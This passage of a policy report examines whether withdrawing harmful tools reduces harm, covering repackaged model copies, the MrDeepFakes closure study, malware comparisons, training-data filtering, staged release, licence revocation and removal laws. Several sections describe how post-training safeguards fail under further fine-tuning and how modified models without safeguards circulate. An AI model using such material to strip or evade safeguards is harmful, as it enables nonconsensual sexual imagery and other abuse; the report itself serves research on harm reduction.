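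To repackage a model, someone stores its weights with fewer digits, which makes the file much smaller but lowers quality somewhat, and converts it to a format that ordinary computers can use. The result is a complete model that does not need the original page or file. If a host deletes the original, people who have the smaller version can keep using it, and others can still download it from the account that posted it. Searching for the original file's hash won't find these copies, because compression changes the file's contents and therefore its hash. The host would have to identify each compressed version separately. An adapter that volunteers re-upload unchanged keeps its hash, so the same search can find it.

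Copies make removal less reliable even when a host looks for them. If the host has an 80% chance of finding each file, independently of the others, it would eliminate a model with no copies 80% of the time. It would eliminate a model with an original and two copies only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), because it would have to find all three files.

Copies were spread unevenly around the average of 2.4. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine for each, while the remaining originals averaged fewer than two. A widely copied producer's models are therefore much harder to remove than a hobbyist's only model that nobody repackaged. Of the producers, 61% had published only one model.

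Three accounts made 52% of all the copies. A host trying to limit the supply would have far less work targeting these accounts than targeting the producers, of whom there were at least 1,055. Deleting all the three accounts' repackaged models would cut the number of copies from 8,164 to 3,959, or from 2.4 per original to 1.1. 10a Labs therefore calls redistribution the narrowest point in the system.

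The gain might not last, because the originals would remain and repackaging is largely automatic. The busiest account takes public requests, and users have started about 3,000 discussions there. If it closed, those users could take their requests to one of the thousand or so other accounts doing the same work. Customers of seized booters likewise found other suppliers within weeks. Anyone opening a new account would need some computing power and storage, but not the skill to modify a model.

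A partial test has already happened, but nobody measured the result. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face with its 936 copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs writes that these persist as copies elsewhere, which is plausible, but gives no count. A useful follow-up would measure how many of the 936 models had another compressed version, how soon somebody replaced the missing ones, and whether downloads recovered.

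Closing such accounts would also affect people who use them for harmless models. Models without safeguards made up 80% and 74% of the output of the two busiest accounts, but only 6% of the third's. A host could instead delete only the models without safeguards, but that takes more work than closing an account and leaves the operator free to post more.

Restricting access to a model may work best at the registry, a catalogue from which a program can fetch a model by name. Of the 1,643 GitHub applications in 10a Labs' survey, 43% mentioned the same registry, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications used one family of modified models, mainly because it was available in that registry by default. If the registry dropped the family, developers could still get the files elsewhere and existing copies would keep working. But beginners would have to find and install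 a file themselves, and some would probably give up or choose a different model.

These counts cover only Hugging Face and public GitHub projects, and they rely on the same unchecked AI sorting as the survey's other results. They also measure repositories, several of which may hold the same weights, rather than downloads. They show that a removed model can easily remain available, but it is still unknown whether removal reduced its use.

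### When MrDeepFakes closed

In 2018, Reddit closed its main forum for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Many members moved to a new site, MrDeepFakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The site became one of the largest places to publish sexual deepfake videos and learn to make them.

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent. A week later MrDeepFakes closed, saying that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) treated the two events as one and studied what happened on 4chan and two other sites, which they anonymized as Website A and Website B.

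The study used synthetic control to estimate how many posts there would have been without the vote and the closure, building the comparison from other parts of the same site. All three sites have sections for many kinds of pornography, and a law on fake images should not affect most of them.

No single section is likely to rise and fall exactly like the deepfake section, but a mixture of several may come close. The method looks for the mixture that best matches the deepfake section before the event. Each section gets a weight, w, which cannot be negative, and the weights add up to 1. They then stay fixed, and the mixture continues as an estimate of what would have happened:

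Effect in a week = deepfake posts − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

In an invented example, the best match for the deepfake section is a mix of 60% of one section and 40% of another. If those two sections have 1,000 and 500 posts in a later week, the estimate for the deepfake section is 800. If it has 1,100, the estimated effect is 300 extra posts.

To check whether a gap might be due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if each had been the one affected. For each section, they compared the size of the gaps after the event with their size before it. If the deepfake section diverged more than all 26 others, it ranked first out of 27, which would happen by chance one time in 27, a probability of 0.037. The table gives their results, averaged over the 23 weeks after the vote. Newly active contributors are people who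 had posted nothing in the previous two months.

| Site and measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| 4chan, posts on the request board | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active contributors to that tag | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
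| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Five measures rose, and the other two showed no significant change. Website A had 737 extra posts a week, or about 17,000 over 23 weeks, which is more than a fifth of all the posts in its deepfake section during the study. Attacks fell for some weeks after the police seized booters, but the only comparable pause in this case was a small dip in AI-generated posts on Website B, which lasted until mid-June.

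The results for Website B are the least clear. Uploaders choose their own tags, so some may have switched from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated" without changing what they posted. The "AI-generated" tag can also cover pictures of invented people, and "Celebrities" includes genuine photographs. A post can have several tags, so the gaps cannot be added together.

A more general weakness in the results for all three sites is the assumption that, without the two events, interest in deepfakes would have kept moving in step with interest in ordinary pornography. The tools for making fake images and short videos were improving quickly, and better tools would bring more posts to the deepfake sections but not to the others. The estimates would then include those extra posts as an effect of the vote and the closure. The ranking test can't detect this mistake, because it shows only that the deepfake section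 diverged from the others, not why.

### An early rise and an outage

Posts on Website A began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April. The House had not yet voted and MrDeepFakes had not yet closed, so neither event explains the start of the rise. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law. Britain's Online Safety Act also required sites to complete an assessment of illegal content by 16 March, which may have led some people to change sites.

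They repeated the calculation with 16 March as the starting date and found about the same average gap, 763 posts a week instead of 737, so the size of the increase does not depend much on the date. But this does not show what caused the increase. People who left MrDeepFakes because it had closed could not have arrived on Website A seven weeks before the closure. Some may have expected trouble and left early, but MrDeepFakes blamed its closure on the sudden loss of a supplier, so it probably gave its users little warning.

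An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and the site returned only three days before the House vote on 28 April. Posts on the request board were slightly below their estimate before the outage and rose above it soon after the vote. Every section had to recover at the same time, and people who request pictures may have returned faster than people who browse. That could explain a surge in May, but it is a poor explanation for a gap that averaged 3,294 posts a week until the end of September.

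The 4chan result also rests on fewer comparisons, because only ten sections qualified for the test. A section would rank first by chance one time in ten, and the paper marks the result as significant only because no better score was possible. The board's content is clearer. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts and found that 86.1% asked for a fake sexual image, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

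Civitai restricted content showing real people five days before the House vote and banned models of them the following month, both close to the dates the study was designed to test. These changes probably either reduced the number of deepfakes by making the tools scarcer or sent people to forums to look for the models they had lost. The data can't separate either effect from those of the law and the closure.

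### What the closed site took with it

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured the gains on other sites but did not subtract what MrDeepFakes had lost, so posts that simply moved to another site would count as gains. Their figures allow a rough check. MrDeepFakes had accumulated 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of 134 a week. Weekly posts on Website A alone rose by more than five times that number. MrDeepFakes was probably busier at the end than in its early years, but even if it had been receiving 400 posts a week, the total across sites would still have risen.

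This supports their conclusion that posting did not fall overall on the sites they studied, but it weakens their explanation that the activity had mainly moved from one site to another. At MrDeepFakes' average posting rate, its former users could have supplied at most 134 of Website A's 737 extra posts, or 18%, unless they posted far more often after moving.

Website A gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than expected over the 23 weeks, while only 1,880 people had ever posted images or videos on MrDeepFakes. Some of the 2,560 may be the same person counted again after two months of inactivity, and others may have watched videos on MrDeepFakes without posting any. Even so, many must have come from elsewhere or been new to deepfakes.

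Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also argue that all three sites had more activity in the study year than MrDeepFakes had in its lifetime. Website B's 43,981 posts tagged "AI-generated" are slightly fewer than MrDeepFakes's total. Adding its 10,566 posts tagged "Fakes" puts it above that total, unless many posts have both tags. Post counts are also a poor way to compare sites, because a post on 4chan may be a one-line reply while a post elsewhere may contain a large set of images.

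The study also leaves out people who watched without posting. There were many more of them than posters, and it matters to victims how many people see a fake. MrDeepFakes had a large collection in one place, where anyone could search for a name. Copies of many videos probably survive, but the closure may have reduced how many people came across them. Comparing visits to MrDeepFakes and the three sites before and after May would help show whether it did.

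The closure may have persuaded many former contributors to stop, but these data could not show it. At MrDeepFakes's average posting rate, if half of them had stopped, other sites would have received about 67 fewer posts a week, which is less than a tenth of the rise on Website A.

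## How far do the malware findings apply to generative models?

Researchers have followed leaked malware for well over a decade, but the record of withdrawn AI tools is much thinner. Evidence from Mirai or LockBit can fill the gaps only where a surviving copy of a model behaves like a surviving copy of malware. Often it doesn't, though not all of the differences weaken the case for withdrawal.

### Servers and payments

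A ransomware gang needs systems for negotiating with victims and collecting their money, and a botnet operator needs a server that the hijacked devices can reach. Police could seize such systems from LockBit and the booters, and Utku Sen could recover victims' keys from one. A person who runs an image model on a home computer needs no such system. Once he has the file, he can work offline, and nobody else needs to know until he shares a picture.

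Withdrawal is less effective for generative models that run on private computers than for malware, though only indirectly. A malware author who takes down his page cannot seize his users' servers, but the police may do so later. Models on private computers have no central server whose loss would stop all the users at once.

However, many people who want a fake nude upload a photograph to a website or bot and never handle a model file. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 such "nudifier" services for people without technical skill. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 62 of 85 nudify sites relied on two hosting or delivery companies, which could therefore disrupt most of the sites together. Payment companies seem to have less power. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarise research in which sites and creators who lost one source of income usually found another,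 and Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after losing its card processor. The booter seizures are therefore a fair guide to what would happen if nudify sites were disrupted, including how quickly customers might find a replacement.

### Defence against surviving copies

Antivirus updates and patches, such as those that ended Mirai's peak, make every copy of a leaked program less useful, including copies that withdrawal can't remove.

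Computer users can patch their software against leaked malware, but a woman has no equivalent protection against fake nudes, because her photographs are already online or in the hands of someone she knows. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) separates the harm of spreading a sexual image from the harm of making it, which violates the person's sexual privacy even if nobody else sees the result. Detection can limit only the spreading, and it misses some images. Of the 15,902 fake sexual images that *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified after they were posted on one 4chan board, a commercial detector recognised 13,539. The other 2,363, about 15%, were real photographs with only the clothing altered, and the researchers had to train their own detector to find them.

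Without patches, people can use a generative model for longer, but the earlier simple model suggests that this hardly changes the proportion of use that a withdrawal prevents. In its invented starting case, a tenth of users give up each month and the withdrawal avoids 2,005 user-months in a year, or 12% of the total. If only 2% gave up each month, the withdrawal would avoid 2,663 user-months, because each person it stopped would have continued for longer. Total use would also rise, to 23,983 user-months, so the share avoided would fall only to 11%. Restricting access matters more when there are no patches, because patches are the other means of limiting harm.

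This applies to pictures of people more than to other uses of AI. When a language model finds a flaw in a program, the program's maker can fix it, as with malware. Voice cloning falls somewhere between. A bank can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but a grandmother who gets a call in a clone of her grandson's voice can rely only on her own suspicion.

### What a derivative costs

Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, estimated the work behind the malware programs in the MalSource collection, which date from 1975 to 2016. They used COCOMO, a formula that software managers use to budget projects. It starts from L, the number of lines of code in thousands, and for small, experienced teams it gives:

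Effort in person-months = 2.4 × L^1.05

Duration in months = 2.5 × effort^0.38

Zeus has 61,752 lines of code, which represents about 182 person-months of work, or ten people working for 18 months. Most programs from the 1990s took about one person-month. Calleja and colleagues describe the growth as nearly tenfold per decade, but their fitted rate of 11% a year gives slightly less than threefold growth per decade. The tenfold figure fits the largest programs better than typical ones.

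Calleja and colleagues warn that the estimates are better for comparing programs than as absolute amounts. The formula counts copied lines as if somebody had written them from scratch, and its estimate of a team of ten for Zeus fits badly with the usual view that Zeus had a single main author. The data also end years before AI could write code.

An adapter takes far fewer resources to make. Hawkins and colleagues found that about 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and 15 minutes can be enough to make a model imitate one person. Wang and colleagues studied 23,947 image models, of which 22,806 (95%) were adapters.

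Comparing eighteen months with fifteen minutes is misleading, though, because it sets an original against a derivative. Derivatives of malware also take little work to make, as users of the LockBit builder and many of Mirai's copyists showed. Zeus should instead be compared with a base model, which few organisations have the data and computing power to build.

A renamed copy of Mirai and an adapter for a generative model are both easy to make, but the copy attacks the same devices as the original, while the adapter can be used to target a new victim. Removing one adapter achieves less than its popularity might suggest, because anyone with the base model and some photographs can make another in 15 minutes. Withdrawing a base model could achieve much more. Of the 22,135 models in Wang and colleagues' data with a listed base model, 79% come from three families. But a developer would have to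 act very early, before thousands of people had built on the model, and this has usually happened by the time misuse is obvious.

### Ageing

Malware becomes less useful as the systems it attacks change. Calleja and colleagues found that programs sharing a piece of code were mostly written within one to four years of each other. They suggest that the same people or cooperating groups wrote them, but the pattern would also appear if old code stopped being useful. One exception fits this second explanation. About 3,000 lines describing the inner workings of Windows appear in a program from 2004 and in others from 2013 and 2014, presumably because that part of Windows had changed little. Mirai has similarly lasted because people still connect cameras and routers with weak passwords.

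A model file never stops working, but better free models overtake it. Hawkins and colleagues saw uploads of models that imitate celebrities jump in August 2024, when the image model Flux came out. By December, 44.3% of the Flux adapters on Civitai imitated real people. Withdrawing an older model that summer would have done little to reduce harm by winter.

Yet old image models remain popular. Around the start of 2025, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face, against about 1.1 million for the main version of the newer Flux. Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs less powerful hardware, and thousands of existing adapters work only with its family. Newer models are also not always better for abuse. The Stable Diffusion 1.x family has tens of thousands of sexual derivatives on Civitai, but Kamachee and colleagues found only 186 from its successor, whose developer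 had filtered sexual images out of the training data. Withdrawing an old model therefore does little to reduce harm unless its replacements are safer.

Language models are replaced faster. On the financial research tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), the open model Kimi K3 scored 46.4%, against 46.8% for GPT 5.6 Sol and 49.2% for Claude Fable 5. Open models reached this level within two months of the closed models' release. Skill at financial research is not the same as usefulness to a criminal, but such fast catch-up is a bad sign for withdrawals. If, in the starting case, an equally harmful free model appears two months after the withdrawal and everyone the withdrawal had stopped switches to it, the withdrawal avoids about 75 user-months instead of 2,005.

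### Hardware

Ransomware runs on the victim's computer, so the attacker's machine hardly matters. A generative model needs a lot of graphics memory, which might stop some people from using one. *From Celebrities to Anyone* reports that a popular image model needs 8 GB and a video model 24 GB, which it describes as out of reach for many users. Hawkins and colleagues give the same 24 GB for training an adapter and call it widely accessible. Both descriptions are reasonable, because only some of the best consumer graphics cards have that much memory, and a hobbyist may own one but a schoolboy probably doesn't.

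Expensive hardware limits who can make a fake more than it limits who can obtain one, because a schoolboy without the hardware can ask a hobbyist who has it. In the 4chan study, 34% of the fakes were videos, despite the hardware needed to make them. A small group of active producers served a much larger number of people making requests, and the busiest producer posted 780 items.

According to *OpenJarvis* (2026), in April 2026 a $599 graphics card or a $999 desktop computer could run text models with about eight or nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Machines costing $1,999 to $8,900 could run models with more than 100 billion. The smaller models do not score far below the larger ones on standard tests. In one comparison in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the most energy-efficient reasoning models scored 78 to 84 on a single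 consumer card and 86 to 90 on eight server cards. The gap may be larger on long, difficult tasks.

The largest open models are too large to run on a home computer. Tse and colleagues conclude that their misuse is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors, because running and adapting them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Withdrawal is therefore more effective for very large models than for small ones, since most people would have to use the large ones through a company's servers, and the company can remove a model for all its customers at once. The same applies to anyone who uses image models this way. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models they studied on offer through two such companies, 3,928 of them at one. If that company removed them, its customers would have to find another provider or a suitable computer. The companies publish no usage figures, so the number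 of people affected is unknown.

File size might also deter people, but none of these studies tested this. DeepNude's 2.1 GB model spread easily through file-sharing networks. A model fifty times that size would take longer to share, but this would hardly be a problem for anyone with a machine able to run it.

### Money and grudges

Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate may give up sooner than ransomware gangs and botnet operators, who want money and expect obstacles. Kamachee and colleagues think obstacles could matter especially here because many of the perpetrators are minors with little technical skill.

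There is good evidence that such people are a large part of the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes schools reporting pupils who used nudify apps on classmates. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, finds more and more underage perpetrators, who take everyday photographs from their victims' social media accounts. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Money did not seem to motivate most of the people who made celebrity models for Civitai. The models earned about $1,500 in tips in total, or roughly four cents each, although some makers may have earned more elsewhere.

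It is still a hypothesis that small obstacles stop these people. Kamachee and colleagues support it with research on piracy, including a finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. This shows that casual users respond to inconvenience. But someone who gives up on pirating a film can buy it, while a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative. When blocked, the teenager might drop the idea or look for another app, and the piracy figures can't show which.

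Booters are a closer parallel than ransomware, since many of their customers were also teenagers who wanted to target someone. Seizures drove most customers away from particular sites but reduced attacks only briefly. Similarly, more fake sexual images appeared elsewhere after MrDeepFakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that many users knew about the new American law and were not deterred. But the people they studied had already joined a site for such images, so the study is weak evidence about a pupil who might try an app once. A better test would compare the number of cases schools reported before and after a popular app disappeared.

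Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also name money as one of the main motives for this abuse. It probably motivates the people who run nudify services more than it does their customers. Those operators will probably behave much like booter operators and reopen if they can.

### What carries over

The finding that withdrawn code survives carries over best. A model is no harder to copy than malware, and the copy keeps working without updates. A few capable suppliers also seem to play the same role in both cases, whether they rent out Zeus, repackage language models or make videos for strangers on a forum. Researchers face the same measurement problem too, because counting Mirai samples or mirrored image models doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

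The findings on police takedowns apply to nudify sites and to models on a company's servers, where operators can lose customers and police can seize addresses, but not to files on private computers. The findings on ending support apply only partly. Users of an abandoned model may need somebody to keep the surrounding software working, as volunteers did for VibeVoice, but unlike malware users, they don't need new versions to get past antivirus programs.

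The limits on what beginners gained from leaked malware do not apply to fake images. An image model does nearly all the work for the user, unlike a ransomware builder, so keeping it from a beginner may prevent the harm altogether. Fake images also have no equivalent to Hidden Tear's recoverable keys, because no key can undo the harm of a picture that other people have seen.

People who make fake nudes do not compete for victims the way Mirai's operators competed for devices, because one person's picture does not prevent another's. Each time a withdrawal makes a user stop, rather than switch to another tool, it therefore likely prevents more harm than removing one more Mirai operator would have.

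## What can be done besides withdrawal, and when is withdrawal still worthwhile?

A developer who wants to limit what surviving copies can do has to act before anyone copies the tool. Utku Sen did this by planting a flaw in Hidden Tear that every copy then contained. AI developers can go further by leaving harmful material out of a model's training data, so that no copy has learned from it.

### Leaving harmful material out of training

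O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering dangerous biology out of training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and filtered the data for some of them first. An AI model compiled a list of telling terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to possible weapons, and the filter flagged any document that contained two or more of those terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a second program, which restored harmless ones and so lowered the share removed at that stage to about 5%. The second program used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

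The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gave 46% correct, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores in other subjects did not drop.

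The main advantage of filtering was that it was hard to undo. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models still did poorly on the dangerous questions after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Even training on harmless text quickly undid one of these added safeguards, while it had no effect on the filtered models. Many people adapt open models for innocent purposes, so once a model has escaped, they could disable such a safeguard by accident.

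Filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, though the researchers note that anyone who can find such a passage can read it without a model. No safeguard they tried withstood further training combined with supplied text. Their attacks took only about 17 hours on two server-grade graphics processors, so a determined attacker could go on much longer. They think good training material would be harder to get, and say the documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size, so the result may not hold for the most capable ones.

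How well filtering works also depends on the kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small part of its data, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. In an update to that year's *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also think filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text. They add that it can remove abilities customers want, such as strong coding skills, which are also useful for cyberattacks.

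Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open models, faced this difficulty in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, amid growing fear of AI-powered attacks. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights, but that Moonshot also says the model rivals the best American ones at coding.

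Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more training added, much of it in coding. The company presumably filtered only the data for that later training. A model that gets better at finding and repairing faults in software will probably also get better at exploiting them, whether or not it has read about attacks. Developers can remove dangerous facts about viruses and leave most of biology intact, but there may be no similar way to remove a model's hacking ability without also removing its ability to program.

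### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

For image models, the best evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, whose developer filtered one generation and then apparently stopped filtering. Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations by counting the models that people had derived from each and shared on Civitai. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Generation | Released | Sexual images in training data | Derivatives tagged as sexual | Sexual derivatives per 100 others | Other derivatives (approx.) |
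|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August to October 2022 | Yes | 37,075 | 49 | 75,700 |
| 2.x | From November 2022 | Filtered out | 186 | 20 | 930 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 69 | 27,600 |

Searches for sexual pictures made with each generation showed the same pattern, returning more than 179,000 results for 1.x, 128 for 2.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues interpret this as a strong association between filtering and less sexual use, but say other changes to the models may have contributed.

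The last column suggests that most of the drop in sexual derivatives happened because people did not want the filtered model for anything. Sexual derivatives fell about 200-fold from 1.x to 2.x, but other derivatives also fell about 80-fold. If 2.x had been as popular as 1.x, it would still have had about 15,000 sexual derivatives, even though they made up a lower proportion of the total. The filter may have caused the unpopularity, since users complained that 2.0 was poor at nudity, celebrities and imitating artists. They could keep using 1.x, which was still free to download. After the backlash, Stability AI seems to have gone back to training on sexual images. Filtering a new model therefore does little about the old one, and a company that filters its model risks losing users if its competitors do not.

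Filtering can also fail outright, as it did with Wan 2.x, a family of video models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had scored all its training data for inappropriate content and filtered it. Yet when Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for ten families of video models, Wan accounted for 16% of the results in ordinary communities and 40% in communities for sexual content. Alibaba did not answer their questions, so it is unclear whether the filter was weak or users trained the missing ability back in. Kamachee and colleagues think that enough further training can always restore a filtered ability. Filtering may have looked more durable in biology because good training material on biological weapons is probably scarce, whereas pornography is easy to find.

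### Keeping the option to withdraw

A developer who offers a model on its own servers before publishing the weights can withdraw it completely until the weights are out. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service from 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, so it had twelve days in which it could have cut off every user. Tse and colleagues describe a more deliberate staged release by Z.AI, the company that co-wrote their framework. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then gave other users access through servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If Microsoft had withdrawn WizardLM-2 during a hosted stage, no copies would have remained in circulation.

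Twelve days may be too short to discover misuse, and some misuse begins only when people can adapt the weights themselves. Control over a hosted model helps only if the company uses it. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI, made up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour with its image editor, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. xAI could have switched the feature off at any time. None of the ten developers of open video models in Kamachee and colleagues' study reported staging a release or testing how the model behaved after further training for sexual content.

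### Measures against copies already in circulation

Once copies are out, other companies have more power over them than the developer does. Hosting sites can focus on the few accounts that repackage most copies, though other accounts could start repackaging them instead.

Search engines can hide copies from newcomers, and the piracy research suggests that this deters some casual users. It would not stop people who already belong to a forum where members share links.

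Payment companies can push a host to change its rules, as they did with Civitai, but they have less power to shut it down. App stores could refuse to carry nudify apps. That would stop people who don't look elsewhere, but the Telegram bot that followed DeepNude didn't need its own app, and nudify websites work in any browser.

Victims can be helped even if the copies of the tool are never found. Although a fake image can't be reversed with a decryption key, as some ransomware can, the websites hosting it can take it down, and American law now requires many of them to do so.

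### Can a developer revoke a licence?

DeepNude's maker announced that nobody any longer had the right to use his program. A developer who has published a tool under a standard open-source licence cannot simply withdraw that right. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) explains that people who took WizardLM-2 under its Apache licence may go on using and sharing it, even if Microsoft objects. The GPL, another common licence, ends the rights of a user who breaks its terms, and the Apache licence ends a user's patent rights if he sues over patents in the software, but neither lets a developer end the licence because he regrets granting it. The MIT licence, which covered VibeVoice, does not mention revocation.

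Gagnon and colleagues propose a modifiable version of these licences. The developer could require everyone to install a newer version, accept new restrictions or stop using the tool, but would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to comply. In their example, a developer learns that somebody is using the developer's model, which analyses how people walk, for mass surveillance. The developer bans that use for everyone and gives users 30 days to comply.

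Such a licence would not disable any copies. Git, which most code-sharing sites run on, gives developers no way to send a notice to people who have copied a project, and some people who keep intermediate copies will have abandoned them. Criminals would ignore the notice even if they received it. Those most likely to obey are companies, which check their licences, and volunteers like those who kept VibeVoice going, who had mostly done nothing wrong.

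Revocation might have more effect on mirrors. If copyright protects model weights, which is unsettled, anyone who kept sharing them after a revocation would infringe it. The developer could then use the American procedure under which hosts remove infringing material on request. In 2024 Gagnon and colleagues found no equally clear rule for material that is merely harmful. However, the developer would have to choose the modifiable licence before release, and Gagnon and colleagues accept that some users would avoid software they might later have to give up.

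### What could recall mean for weights?

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Although the Act calls one of these measures withdrawal, a removal at the Commission's request would be closer to a takedown, since the developer would not have made the decision.

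The Act defines a recall of an AI system, meaning a product that a company builds with a model, as any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. If the same definition were applied to a hosted model, the provider would switch the model off. The definition fits weights less well, because someone can return a file and still keep a copy, which the provider cannot disable. The provider could probably do no more than delete its own files, ask hosts to remove theirs, tell known customers to stop using their copies, and revoke the licence if its terms allow. Because a recall is defined by its aim, a provider might satisfy the Commission while thousands of copies still worked.

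The Commission could also turn to some of the people who have modified the model. Tse and colleagues explain that, under the Act's Code of Practice, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider when the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the safeguards from a very capable model might qualify, but compressing a model so that it runs on a laptop probably would not. Many of the people who make these changes publish under nicknames, and some live outside the EU.

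### Removing the pictures

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the American law that the House passed a week before MrDeepFakes closed, covers images instead of tools. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the Act's removal rules on 19 May 2026. Platforms that carry users' content must now let people report intimate images published without their consent, including AI-generated ones. According to the FTC (2026), a platform must remove the image, and any identical copies it knows of, within 48 hours of a valid request.

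Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that people who post such images can face criminal penalties and that platforms face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a site that ignored a hundred could owe $5.3 million. The FTC (2026) advises businesses to give each request a number and keep the victim informed. It also runs a website for reporting platforms that do not act, and its chairman tells victims in a video message to use the site if 48 hours pass.

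Enforcement began with warnings. The FTC wrote to at least 15 companies before the deadline, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement* describes warnings to 12 companies that offered AI image-manipulation tools and seemed to have no proper way for victims to request removal. In its template letter to nudify services, the FTC tells them to stop any conduct that could break the law and to contact the agency within 48 hours about how they will comply. The FTC also cites a 2018 case in which it used its general consumer-protection law against the publication of intimate images, so it may not rely on the new Act alone.

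Unlike withdrawal, the Act works whichever tool made the picture. But the victim has to know that the picture exists and where it is. Sites must remove identical copies, but a person with a surviving model can make a new picture of the same woman, which she must report separately. IAPP expects the law to cover messaging services as well as social media, although it is unclear how broadly the agency will read it. The removal duty doesn't require a site to delete the model that made the image. Some American states have gone further. Kamachee and colleagues point to an April 2025 Arkansas law that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that people used for deepfakes, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards against them.

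### Arguments over withdrawal itself

The simplest reason to withdraw a harmful tool is to stop contributing to the harm and making money from it. DeepNude's maker gave this reason, writing that he did not want to be the one selling it. Critics can reply that someone else will supply the tool, so withdrawal does nothing for the victims. If only results matter, this is a serious objection, and it is stronger when the substitutes are closer. But most people also think they are responsible for what they take part in. Someone may refuse to drive a burglar to a house even if the burglar can easily call a taxi. On that view, a developer has a reason to stop even if the harm continues, but he has to stop completely. DeepNude's maker published his code and sold the licence within a month, so he gave up much less than he had announced.

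Kamachee and colleagues dispute the claim that victims gain nothing. They call it the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and think it encourages a race to the bottom, in which each company excuses itself by pointing to the others. They argue that one company's precautions still prevent accidental and unsophisticated misuse, keep harmful uses out of the mainstream, and let lawmakers target people who deliberately bypass the precautions. Apart from the piracy studies, they offer little evidence for these effects, and the MrDeepFakes study found no overall fall in posting after that site closed. Their argument is more convincing for the first tool of its kind than for one released when many similar tools already exist.

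They also argue that early choices are hard to reverse, and their example resembles a withdrawal. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, published a huge set of image links in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse material among the images in December 2023, and LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained Stable Diffusion and other models on the original, and people still use those models. LAION was right to clean the data, but cleaning it 29 months after release could not change the models already trained on it.

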